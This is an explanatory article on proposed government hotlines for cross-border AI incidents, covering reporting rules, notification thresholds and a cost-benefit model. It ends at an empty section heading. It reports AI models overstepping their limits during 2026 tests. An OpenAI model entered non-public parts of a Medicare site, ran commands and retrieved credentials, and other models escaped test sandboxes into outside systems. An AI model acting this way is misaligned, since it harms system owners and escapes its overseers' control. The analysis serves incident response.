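# Technical hotlines between governments for AI crises: how they would work and whether they can survive political conflict

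## The proposal and where it came from

A technical hotline for AI crises is a standing channel through which specialists in different governments can reach each other quickly when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens harm across a border. The cause may be a malfunction, deliberate misuse, an attacker who has taken control of the system, or behaviour its makers did not expect. Older fields already have similar channels. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up a crisis line between their leaders, and teams that deal with computer break-ins have networks for reaching their counterparts abroad. For AI, the idea was still mostly limited to articles and conference panels at the start of 2026.

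On 17 February 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and formerly its first digital minister, proposed such a line for Asia in a speech to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Tang argued that diplomats need years to draft a text, build consensus and ratify the result, while an AI crisis can unfold in milliseconds. Tang called this the incompatibility between "diplomatic and algorithmic time". The speech cited the flash crash of 2010, when US markets plunged and recovered within minutes, and a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that organised crime uses AI impersonation to spread fraud across jurisdictions. Tang added that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, make improvised responses even less adequate.

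The examples differ in speed. The flash crash did run at close to machine speed, but a criminal with a cloned voice still has to persuade someone, which takes at least minutes. A hotline with a person at each end couldn't work in milliseconds either. Tang's stated goal was more modest than the rhetoric about speed, namely that governments should already know how to cooperate and with whom when a crisis hits.

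The proposal itself takes up only a few sentences of the speech. Tang called for "a regional AI crisis liaison network", which would be "a technical hotline for the algorithmic age", and wanted it to grow out of two existing bodies: FIRST, a global network of incident response teams, and APCERT, which links such teams in the Asia-Pacific. Tang named three ways of doing this:

- Governments could widen the mandates of the existing networks, so that a team which now takes calls about malicious software would also take calls about a misbehaving AI system.
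- They could place AI experts inside the existing teams.
- They could create new liaison points for AI and plug them into the networks that already exist.

Tang did not choose among these options, which have different drawbacks. A wider mandate is quick to grant, but it alone would not help a team that knows computer viruses well but has never examined a language model. Adding AI experts would help, provided governments can hire them. A separate liaison point could sit with whichever agency already tests AI models, but this would add a step to every exchange with the cyber teams.

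Tang also drew on the cybersecurity model on other occasions. In one set of remarks, Tang wanted to apply the practice of emergency response teams, which share information about vulnerabilities with one another, to the most advanced AI models, and said developers were "quite willing" to share threat assessments and the results of red teaming (friendly attacks that look for weaknesses). Elsewhere, Tang expected national AI safety institutes to do such red teaming together, much as 15 or more countries already join in cyber exercises.

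In New Delhi, Tang also described a domestic precedent. Taiwan's government sends official text messages from a single short number, 111, and each message includes the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number, so that citizens can tell a real message from a fraud. Governments using a hotline would also need to verify that messages are real, since a forged warning could do as much damage as a missed one. Tang did not specify which incidents would justify a call on the regional network, who would answer, what the caller would send or what the receiver would have to do.

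### The session in New Delhi

Tang spoke at a session on "AI crisis diplomacy" that AI Safety Asia (2026), a non-profit founded in 2024, held with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. The registration form, AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy*, describes a 55-minute closed-door meeting, with Tang taking part remotely. The other speakers were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell; Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre that supports international work on AI; Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's digital regulator; and Azizjon Azimi, founding chair of Tajikistan's AI council. None of the listed speakers represented the government of the United States, China or India.

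The discussion focused on three scenarios. In the first, a deepfake (a fabricated but convincing video or recording) damages relations between countries before anyone can verify it. In the second, a cyberattack that uses AI cascades from one jurisdiction to the next. In the third, an autonomous system that controls infrastructure operates in one country, runs on computers in another and affects a third.

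A phone line would do a different job in each case. In the deepfake case, it would need to provide a quick, credible answer about whether the recording is real, and the government best placed to answer may be the one the recording embarrasses. In the cyberattack, it would be useful for advance warning, since the countries the attack reaches last have the most time to prepare. The infrastructure case is the most awkward, because the damage may be visible only to a government that has no authority over the machines.

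AI Safety Asia concluded from the session that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis, as pandemic response and cybersecurity show, but that for AI they lack "operational channels between those responsible for technical evaluation". These channels would connect the people who test AI systems in different countries. Evaluators also need a link to the diplomats and ministers of their own government. Even with excellent links between their evaluators, the three countries in the deepfake scenario could still blunder if an evaluator learned at three in the morning that the video was fake and the foreign ministry did not hear until noon.

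For the sideways link, AI Safety Asia recommended joint testing, in which evaluators from several countries test the same AI system and compare methods and results. The organisation valued the relationships this builds at least as much as the test results, because regulators who have worked together are more willing to call each other and compare what they see before a misunderstanding grows.

The organisers sought at least $60,000 through AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an application on the funding site Manifund, and raised their full goal of $100,000. AI Safety Asia planned to follow the session with two or three closed-door calls with interested governments or institutions, and to send attendees a private memo of two to four pages within ten business days. It would consider the session a success if three or four concrete proposals were then in joint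 design with governments or institutions, at least one of them with the backing of a senior decision-maker.

It is hard to tell whether it passed. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of the calls or of any proposal that came out of them. The press release of 2 March, published one working day before the memo was due, mentions trusted networks and repeated engagement in general terms and names no government that had taken up the idea. The organisers always intended the memo and the calls to be private, so the lack of a public account is only weak evidence that nothing happened. As far as outsiders can see, the regional network is still a proposal.

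### Leaders' lines and technical lines

The word "hotline" usually brings to mind a leaders' hotline, which heads of government or defence chiefs use to make political decisions in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the first one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had taught both sides that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Christian Ruhl (2024) recalls in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its cables to a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador could only pray that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

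A technical hotline connects specialists, while a leaders' hotline lets heads of government find out what the other side intends. The specialists need to know which systems the incident has reached, whether the other side sees the same symptoms and what has worked against them. The nearest existing model is the computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles computer security incidents for a country or an organisation and works with its counterparts abroad.

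Each country on a technical hotline has a contact point, the named office or duty officer that sends and receives messages. A notification is a message telling another government that an incident has happened or may reach it. The sender does not admit fault or name a culprit. The threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which a contact point should send a notification.

Suppose the cyberattack in the second scenario begins in country A. A's CERT finds an AI agent breaking into a power company's control systems, and knows that power companies in country B use the same equipment. The incident is serious enough to pass the threshold, so A's contact point tells B's what the agent does, what equipment it targets, and what slowed it down. B's specialists check their own networks and reply with what they find. Up to this point, no ministers need to be involved. But if someone in B's government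 suspects that A's military released the agent, engineers can't settle that by exchanging log files. Leaders should discuss the suspicion on their own hotline, and while it lasts, B may not believe A's notification.

### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, told the story of the telegraph messenger to argue for an AI line between Washington and Beijing. The article appeared in June 2024 on Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. It draws on two Cold War agreements, the 1963 agreement that created the Washington-Moscow hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which stressed the hotline's use for reporting accidents with nuclear weapons. Ruhl wanted an AI counterpart to the second, under which the two governments would discuss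 AI incidents either on a new line or on the ones they already had, one dating from 1998 and a military one from 2008. They might also notify each other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. Ruhl imagined two calls. In one, an American autonomous craft loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells its Chinese counterpart that the craft's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system from a third country is amassing resources on the world's stock markets and seeking access to critical infrastructure, and the two powers have perhaps minutes to act together. Leaders or commanders would have to handle the first call, because only someone with authority over the craft can vouch for its owners' intentions. The second would need engineers almost at once. Ruhl thought such an agreement was politically achievable and worried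 more about what would happen afterwards, since China had ignored existing crisis channels during the spy balloon incident of 2023.

Weeks after Tang's speech, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made a related recommendation from a more pessimistic starting point in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and private control of the technology make binding coordination close to impossible for now, but that a crisis might briefly break the deadlock for those prepared to act. The preparations they list include both kinds of channel: networks between experts, like those in cybersecurity, and back-channels between decision-makers, modelled on the Cold War "red phone". They would also give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate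 advanced models, a formal role in crisis response. Their example for the expert networks is WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, which in their view drew attention to channels that "can work outside the constraints of national politics", a position very close to Tang's. The example supports this less than the quotation suggests, because in summing up their lessons they credit the response to WannaCry with success within countries. They also read the COVID-19 pandemic in the opposite way from AI Safety Asia, as a cautionary tale in which disputes over the origin of the virus and the standing of experts kept governments from even agreeing on the threat.

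By the autumn the idea had reached governments. In September, US officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Phar and Li objected in the Jakarta Post that a line between two superpowers would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of their technology (*A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, 2026). On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong's stated aim was for countries to learn from one another's failures, which is a slower process than warning a neighbour during one.

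### Trust without alignment

Tang said of the regional network, "This does not require political alignment. It requires technical trust." Tang defines neither term in the speech. Technical trust can reasonably mean confidence that a counterpart is competent, tells the truth about technical facts and handles information as agreed. Political alignment is more ambiguous. It may mean an alliance, shared values, agreement on how to regulate AI, or only a standing willingness on each side to let its specialists talk to the other's.

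If alignment means alliance or shared values, Tang is right that a crisis line can exist without it, since the United States and the Soviet Union had neither when they set up their hotline in 1963. The claim is doubtful if alignment means only that governments permit the contact. A duty officer is a government employee, and the officer's trust in a colleague abroad may count for little if a minister forbids the call, or if lawyers withhold the one technical detail that matters because it would embarrass the country. Building that trust through joint tests and exercises also requires governments to let their people attend. Taiwan has a particular stake in this question because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it cannot rely on ordinary diplomatic channels in an emergency.

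So the claim is best treated as an empirical question. When relations between two governments break down, do their specialists keep answering each other and telling the truth, or does technical trust work only while politicians on both sides allow it?

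## How a government learns of an AI incident that began abroad

A contact point can pass on a warning only if someone has noticed the incident and reported it. When an AI system enters a computer in another country without permission, the computer's owner may see unusual traffic. The company running the AI system is better placed to notice, because it keeps records of what the system did, but someone has to read them. In the best-documented case of 2026, the owner noticed nothing, and the company took almost two months to find the incident in its records and another month to report it.

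### The Medicare case

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, ran a website with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. Researchers and academics used it often. According to the government, the site was separate from the systems that hold claims, payments and personal information.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task, according to the company's description quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model should have answered from published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them, it took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

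The dates are unusually precise because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then reached non-public parts of the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Canberra time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave.

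OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident only because of a different one. In July, two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site AI developers use to store and share code. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs, which numbered in the billions, and its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August.

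OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the access by Canberra time. The usual count of 84 days uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. The email described a security vulnerability, listed what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Gallagher said in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) that someone checks this inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes.

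Nobody read the email on the day it arrived. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September and began to triage it, but did not start checking whether the vulnerability was real until Monday. That day the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up", and analysts worked on the problem overnight. They had confirmed the vulnerability by Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived, on about 19 September.

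Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. The government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had been doing, Gallagher said in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Staff in Canberra had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before disclosing the breach in New York a day after the briefing.

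### What the two sides accept, and what remains in dispute

OpenAI and the Australian government agree on most of the story. Both say the model reached non-public parts of the site without authorisation, and both say they have found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. They also agree that the notification was poor. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the access and for the company's response to it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the disclosure. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive".

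The main challenge to the hacking claim came from a journalist. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site's code and argued that the agent may not have had to get past any barrier. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Albanese had also said that the agent wrote files to an internal server, but Martin suggested that these might be chart images, which the site generated automatically whenever a visitor asked for a chart.

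OpenAI's own account has made the innocent reading harder to defend since that article appeared on 25 September. In the statement of 28 September, the company acknowledged that the model had "discovered a way to gain non-public access", run commands and written files. The email of 10 September had already mentioned that the model created a small test file and then read it back, so by the company's account at least one file was not a chart. Outsiders cannot tell whether some of the other files were chart images without the agent's activity logs, which neither side had released when Martin wrote.

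OpenAI has contradicted itself on a more important point, whether the model accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system). Its September email reported no evidence that the model had, but its statement 18 days later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Presumably the review found more in the meantime. A security team that learns of stolen credentials has to replace them, and the September email gave Services Australia no reason to do so.

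OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also promised immediate notification and regular updates in future (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The updates are as necessary as the speed because an early message will sometimes be wrong.

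OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites, belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Victorian case, OpenAI could not say how far its agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to see, because that depended on the policies of the agency that held the data. The material from the institute appears to have been public. Even a developer with perfect records would need to ask a system's owner whether an incident had occurred, which is another reason for them to make contact early.

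### Where a contact point would have saved time

The prime minister's office heard of the access 92 days after it happened, counted in Canberra time. A contact point would have shortened that delay.

| Step | Time taken | Would a contact point have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery of it | Up to 54 days | No, because nobody knew |
| From the discovery to the email | At least 29 days | Perhaps a little |
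| From the email to its first reading | 35.5 hours | Yes, almost all of it |
| From the first reading to confirmation | 4 days | Partly: work could have started before the weekend |
| From confirmation to the prime minister's office and the cyber coordinator | About 4 days | Yes, if the coordinator's office had been the contact point |

The clearest loss was the day and a half the email sat in an inbox. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre, but the email didn't go there. If OpenAI had written to a duty officer at the national coordinator's office, the coordinator would have heard before the agency, and the AI Safety Institute could have joined in while the engineers were still checking. All of this concerns only nine of the 92 days.

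The 29 days before the email are harder to judge. Kwon's remark about partial information suggests that OpenAI was waiting until it knew more, and a better address would not have prevented that delay. A published Australian contact point that explicitly accepted preliminary reports might have helped. The company may also have had legal reasons for caution. Albanese said that the inquiry into the breach would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a developer that expects this will want its lawyers to review a report closely before sending it. But without any expected consequences, developers would have little reason to report quickly.

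A more basic difficulty with a hotline between governments is that OpenAI is a company. To send its warning over the line, it would first have had to tell an American agency, whose contact point would then have called the Australian one. This extra step would let officials in Washington delay the message or tone it down, but Australia would have heard from a sender it recognised instead of finding the news among hoaxes. Governments could also let developers call the foreign contact point directly, but the line would then need rules for private callers.

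The line might have been more useful for a query from Australia to the United States. If Services Australia had noticed strange requests on the morning of 19 June, Australia's contact point could have asked the American one whether any developer was running agents on Australian websites. OpenAI could then have searched its records for one site and one hour, a far smaller job than reviewing billions of runs. Nobody in Australia noticed the requests, and the government's inquiry is to examine why its security agencies missed them.

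Outsiders could see some traces of the activity. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used public records of web activity to show that agents had been probing the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June, and linked the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI initially thought much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Transluce published its analysis on 23 September, too late to help with the Medicare case, but a national cyber agency could routinely check the same kind of records.

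None of this would have prevented the access, which ended long before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. But for 29 days before the email, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system and the government did not. An earlier message would have let Services Australia repair the site sooner.

### Other test incidents in 2026

Several other models entered outside systems during tests that year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its model Claude entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in environments mistakenly connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and Google said in September that its model Gemini had entered several systems. At Indian businesses, agents under test read confidential company files.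 Much less is known about how the companies told the affected organisations than in the Australian case, where parliament has the emails. Gulf News describes three organisations in Anthropic's cases as unidentified, so outsiders cannot ask them when they heard. OpenAI had contacted the two American organisations in Transluce's analysis by 25 September, three or four months after the activity. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". He was speaking hypothetically, since Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites.

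More notices of this kind are likely. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, expects the work to take months, and has begun to look at less serious cases, such as agents that spam websites. In September it also introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. Because the company sets the framework and decides which cases are serious enough to look at first, a government that relies on such notices learns only of incidents the company has chosen to search for.

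### Who must report, and to whom

Lawmakers have begun to turn some of these notices into duties. The main rules with deadlines are as follows, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
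| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that have signed it | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
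| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (in force since November 2025) | Operators of networks in China | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; provincial internet regulators for most others | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

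Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta declined, so it has to report incidents without undue delay under the Act but has not accepted the code's deadlines, which are set in days. The Act also sets deadlines for incidents with "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

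The American and European deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens, so none of them would have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Any of these deadlines would have required a report at least two weeks before OpenAI's email.

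Probably none of the three would have applied, though, even if New York's act had been in force. California's definition requires death or injury, a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, and New York's amended act follows it closely. Intrusion into a statistics site falls far short of that definition. The European code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. Even if one of the rules had applied, the report would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York, and Services Australia would still not have been notified.

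China's measures instead put the duty to report on the organisation whose network has suffered the incident, whether or not AI was involved, and only if the incident is serious enough. This produces very fast reports, but only from victims that know an incident has happened. Services Australia did not know until it read the email, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until September. China's separate 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which is a different problem.

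None of these rules requires anyone to notify a foreign government. The EU comes closest, because a report to the AI Office can reach authorities in several member states, but this helps only EU countries. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It does not list foreign governments, so a warning to Australia would presumably have to go through the federal government. Congress has passed no equivalent law that would bring such reports to the federal government directly.

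By contrast, China's 2021 provisions on software vulnerabilities forbid people to give details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model found such a flaw in another government's website, the developer might break the law by sending the kind of email that OpenAI sent. The Chinese contact point would then need authority to send the warning itself.

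For a hotline to carry news of incidents like the Medicare one, governments would have to connect it to these domestic rules. The simplest way would be to require the office that receives a developer's report to forward it to the hotline's contact point, within a short deadline of its own, whenever the incident has reached or may reach another country. Governments would also have to widen the definitions in these rules so that developers are required to report such incidents.

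Australia may learn of incidents directly from developers rather than through a foreign government. Its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could require developers that do business in the country to report to it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. Where direct reporting works, it is probably faster than a hotline, but it depends on the developer caring about access to the country's market. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to apologise partly because it wants to expand in Australia. A smaller country, or one where the developer does no business, has less leverage and would have more use for a line to the developer's government.

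## Which incidents should set off a call

When a contact point hears of an incident, its duty officer has to decide whether to tell another government. If the threshold is too high, warnings come too late to help, and if it is too low, the officers receiving them get so many that they stop reading them carefully. Governments have no common rule for this, and specialists disagree about what counts as an incident. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed the question at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, records disagreement over whether incidents include near misses or only proven harm, deliberate misuse or only malfunction, and slow effects on a whole society or only single events.

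### What the definitions cover

A common starting point is the wording that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, approved in 2024. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define AI incidents, and a narrower class of serious ones, by the harm that results. They intended these definitions for a reporting framework and a public incident monitor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has a definition intended for a hotline, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026.

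| | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | IAPS: AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | An event, circumstance or series of events | The same | A discrete event |
| Role of the AI system | Its development, use or malfunction | The same | Its malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour |
| Link to harm | Leads to harm, directly or indirectly | The same | Endangers |
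| Kinds of harm | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious breaches of the same rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Danger to human life or property |
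| Scale | Any | Serious, as each country judges it | Needs an urgent large-scale response |

For a hotline, the choice between "leads to" and "endangers" matters most. The OECD puts events that could plausibly cause harm, including near misses, in a separate class called AI hazards, so a government that promised to report only AI incidents in the OECD's sense could wait until harm had occurred. Under the IAPS definition, it would have to report the danger too.

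The ordinary OECD definition is also far too broad for a duty officer. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material, which doesn't justify an urgent call to another government. Their serious class removes most such cases, but it covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is irreversible as well as serious. Engineers can usually reverse a power cut within hours or days, yet a neighbouring country on the same grid would still want to know about it. The power cut might qualify because of deaths or property damage, but someone would first have to establish those.

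The IAPS definition is narrower in most other respects. It does not cover rights, and the word "discrete" excludes slow problems such as a decline in a model's performance. It also requires that the response be urgent and large-scale, which excludes most small intrusions. The Medicare case would not qualify, because a model's entry into a statistics site put nobody's life at risk and a few engineers could handle the consequences.

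None of the three definitions requires an incident to cross a border. That is reasonable for a database, but a hotline exists to warn other countries, so its rule needs a separate condition about effects abroad.

Some proposals set numerical thresholds. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy brief, would have the two governments report within 48 hours if an AI system causes death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. An officer could apply these thresholds quickly, but the financial one is much too low. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions a single AI-assisted fraud that cost $25.6 million, which is 128 times the threshold but still a matter for the police. A single death,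 however, would not by itself require a report.

In September, American officials proposed a much vaguer standard to China. Their system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and each government can interpret that phrase as it likes. The number in the policy brief is wrong, but both sides could at least see the error and correct it.

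### Two older triggers

Governments have solved a similar problem twice, for radiation and for disease. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout two days later, before Moscow had announced anything. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must notify others "forthwith" when an accident at a facility under its jurisdiction or control meets these conditions:

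- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed or may cross an international border.
- It could be significant for radiological safety in another state.

Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must report an accident if a radioactive release is likely and could affect another country, even if no harm has been proven. The test is whether the accident is significant for that other country, not for the one where it happened. But the convention does not define "significance", so the state that had the accident, which has the most to hide, makes the first judgement. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

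An AI version of the Convention might cover any incident whose effects have crossed or may cross a border and could endanger people or essential services in another state. The duty to notify would fall on the country with jurisdiction over the developer or operator, since it can demand the records. The existing Convention also benefits from fallout setting off detectors abroad, so a government that keeps quiet can expect its neighbours to find out. But an AI agent may leave traces that nobody examines, as in Australia, which makes it much safer for a government to stay silent.

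The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005, give officials more guidance. Annex 2 contains a decision chart with four questions about a disease outbreak or other health event:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

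If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing its assessment. It has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event. A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new subtype of human influenza, always require notification, regardless of the answers. A country that knows too little to answer the questions can consult the WHO in confidence.

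This design suits AI because an event can qualify before anyone knows how bad it is. Suppose governments applied the same questions, reworded for AI, to the Medicare case. The impact was not serious, but it was unusual for a model to break into a government site on its own initiative. There was also a real risk of more such intrusions, since OpenAI's agents had been active on other sites in two countries. Two answers are therefore yes, so the case would require notification even though it fails the IAPS test. An AI hotline has no equivalent of the WHO to receive the report, so governments would have to decide which countries to notify.

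Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose something like the smallpox list for AI in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They name three events that should be reported to other governments at once, even with no confirmed harm: an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model that would be very useful for such misuse; or a system escapes its developer's control. They argue that the developer can see these events but usually can't see the harm that follows. A rule that required proof of harm would therefore rely on developers for evidence they usually don't have.

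### The sender's choice

The officer seldom knows at the moment of deciding whether an event is serious. The choice depends on p, the chance that the event is serious abroad; B, the harm that early notice would avoid if it is; and C, the cost of disclosure. Notification makes sense if

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B.

As an illustration with invented figures, if B = 100 and C = 5, the officer should notify whenever the chance that the warning is important exceeds 5%. If C is 40 instead, the threshold is 40%, and the officer would be right to withhold a warning that has a one-in-three chance of being important.

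Whether other countries hear about an incident therefore depends as much on the risks of disclosing it as on the definition. Disclosure can be embarrassing, create legal trouble for the developer, and alert attackers to an unrepaired flaw. The countries that receive the warning may also punish the country that sent it. When South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Governments that want early warnings about AI would do well to promise not to respond to a notification with sanctions or bans, and to keep its contents confidential.

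The formula also makes the generous assumption that the sender weighs harm abroad as heavily as harm at home. If a government gives foreign harm only a quarter of that weight, B falls to 25. With C = 5, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. With C = 40, it would be 160%, so the government would never notify, even when it is certain. The threshold could fall again if the government expects warnings in return or fears that others will discover its silence. Fear of discovery is a weak incentive for AI incidents, for the reason just given, so a hotline would have to rely more on reciprocity.

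An officer can also wait and investigate. Suppose p is 10%, B is 100, C is 5, and one more day would settle whether the event is serious. Notifying now is worth 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5. Waiting is worth 0.10 × (V − 5), where V is the part of B that a warning could still save after a day. Here C is subtracted inside the brackets because the officer discloses only if the event turns out to be serious. Waiting is better if V is above 55. For a flaw that no one is exploiting, a day's delay may lose almost nothing, so V is close to 100 and waiting is better. For an agent that spreads from network to network by the hour, V may be close to zero, in which case notifying now is better.

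By this calculation, giving notice with partial information is sometimes better than waiting, and more often so as the harm from sending a notice falls. OpenAI went further, telling the Australian inquiry that it is better to inform even with partial information. If the harm from a notice were only 1, waiting would be better only if V were above 91. Governments can reduce that harm by agreeing that a preliminary notice does not count as an admission and that the sender may withdraw it without penalty.

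### The receiver's problem

With a low threshold, most of the calls a government receives may be false alarms. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a network of countries sees 1,000 AI events in a year and 10 of them are serious. A good filter that catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest would miss one serious event and raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990). Only about 15% of the alarms would be real.

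Most alarms are false because serious events are rare, not because the filter is bad. Catching every serious event would add only one true alarm. Reducing the share of harmless events wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% would remove about 40 false alarms, leaving 9 true and 10 false. When serious events are rare, most of the gain comes from ruling out harmless ones, for example by asking the developer one quick question before calling abroad.

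Whether 59 alarms a year is too many depends on what the receiver must do about each one. A duty officer who needs an hour to check each alarm could easily handle that many, which is little more than one a week. If every alarm meant waking a minister, ministers would soon ignore them. The sender should count the receiver's burden as well as its own. If checking each notice adds a burden of 2, the sender's total in the low-burden case rises from 5 to 7 and the threshold from 5% to 7%, which is a small change. Accepting many false alarms is therefore reasonable as long as checking them takes little effort.

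### Sorting messages into tiers

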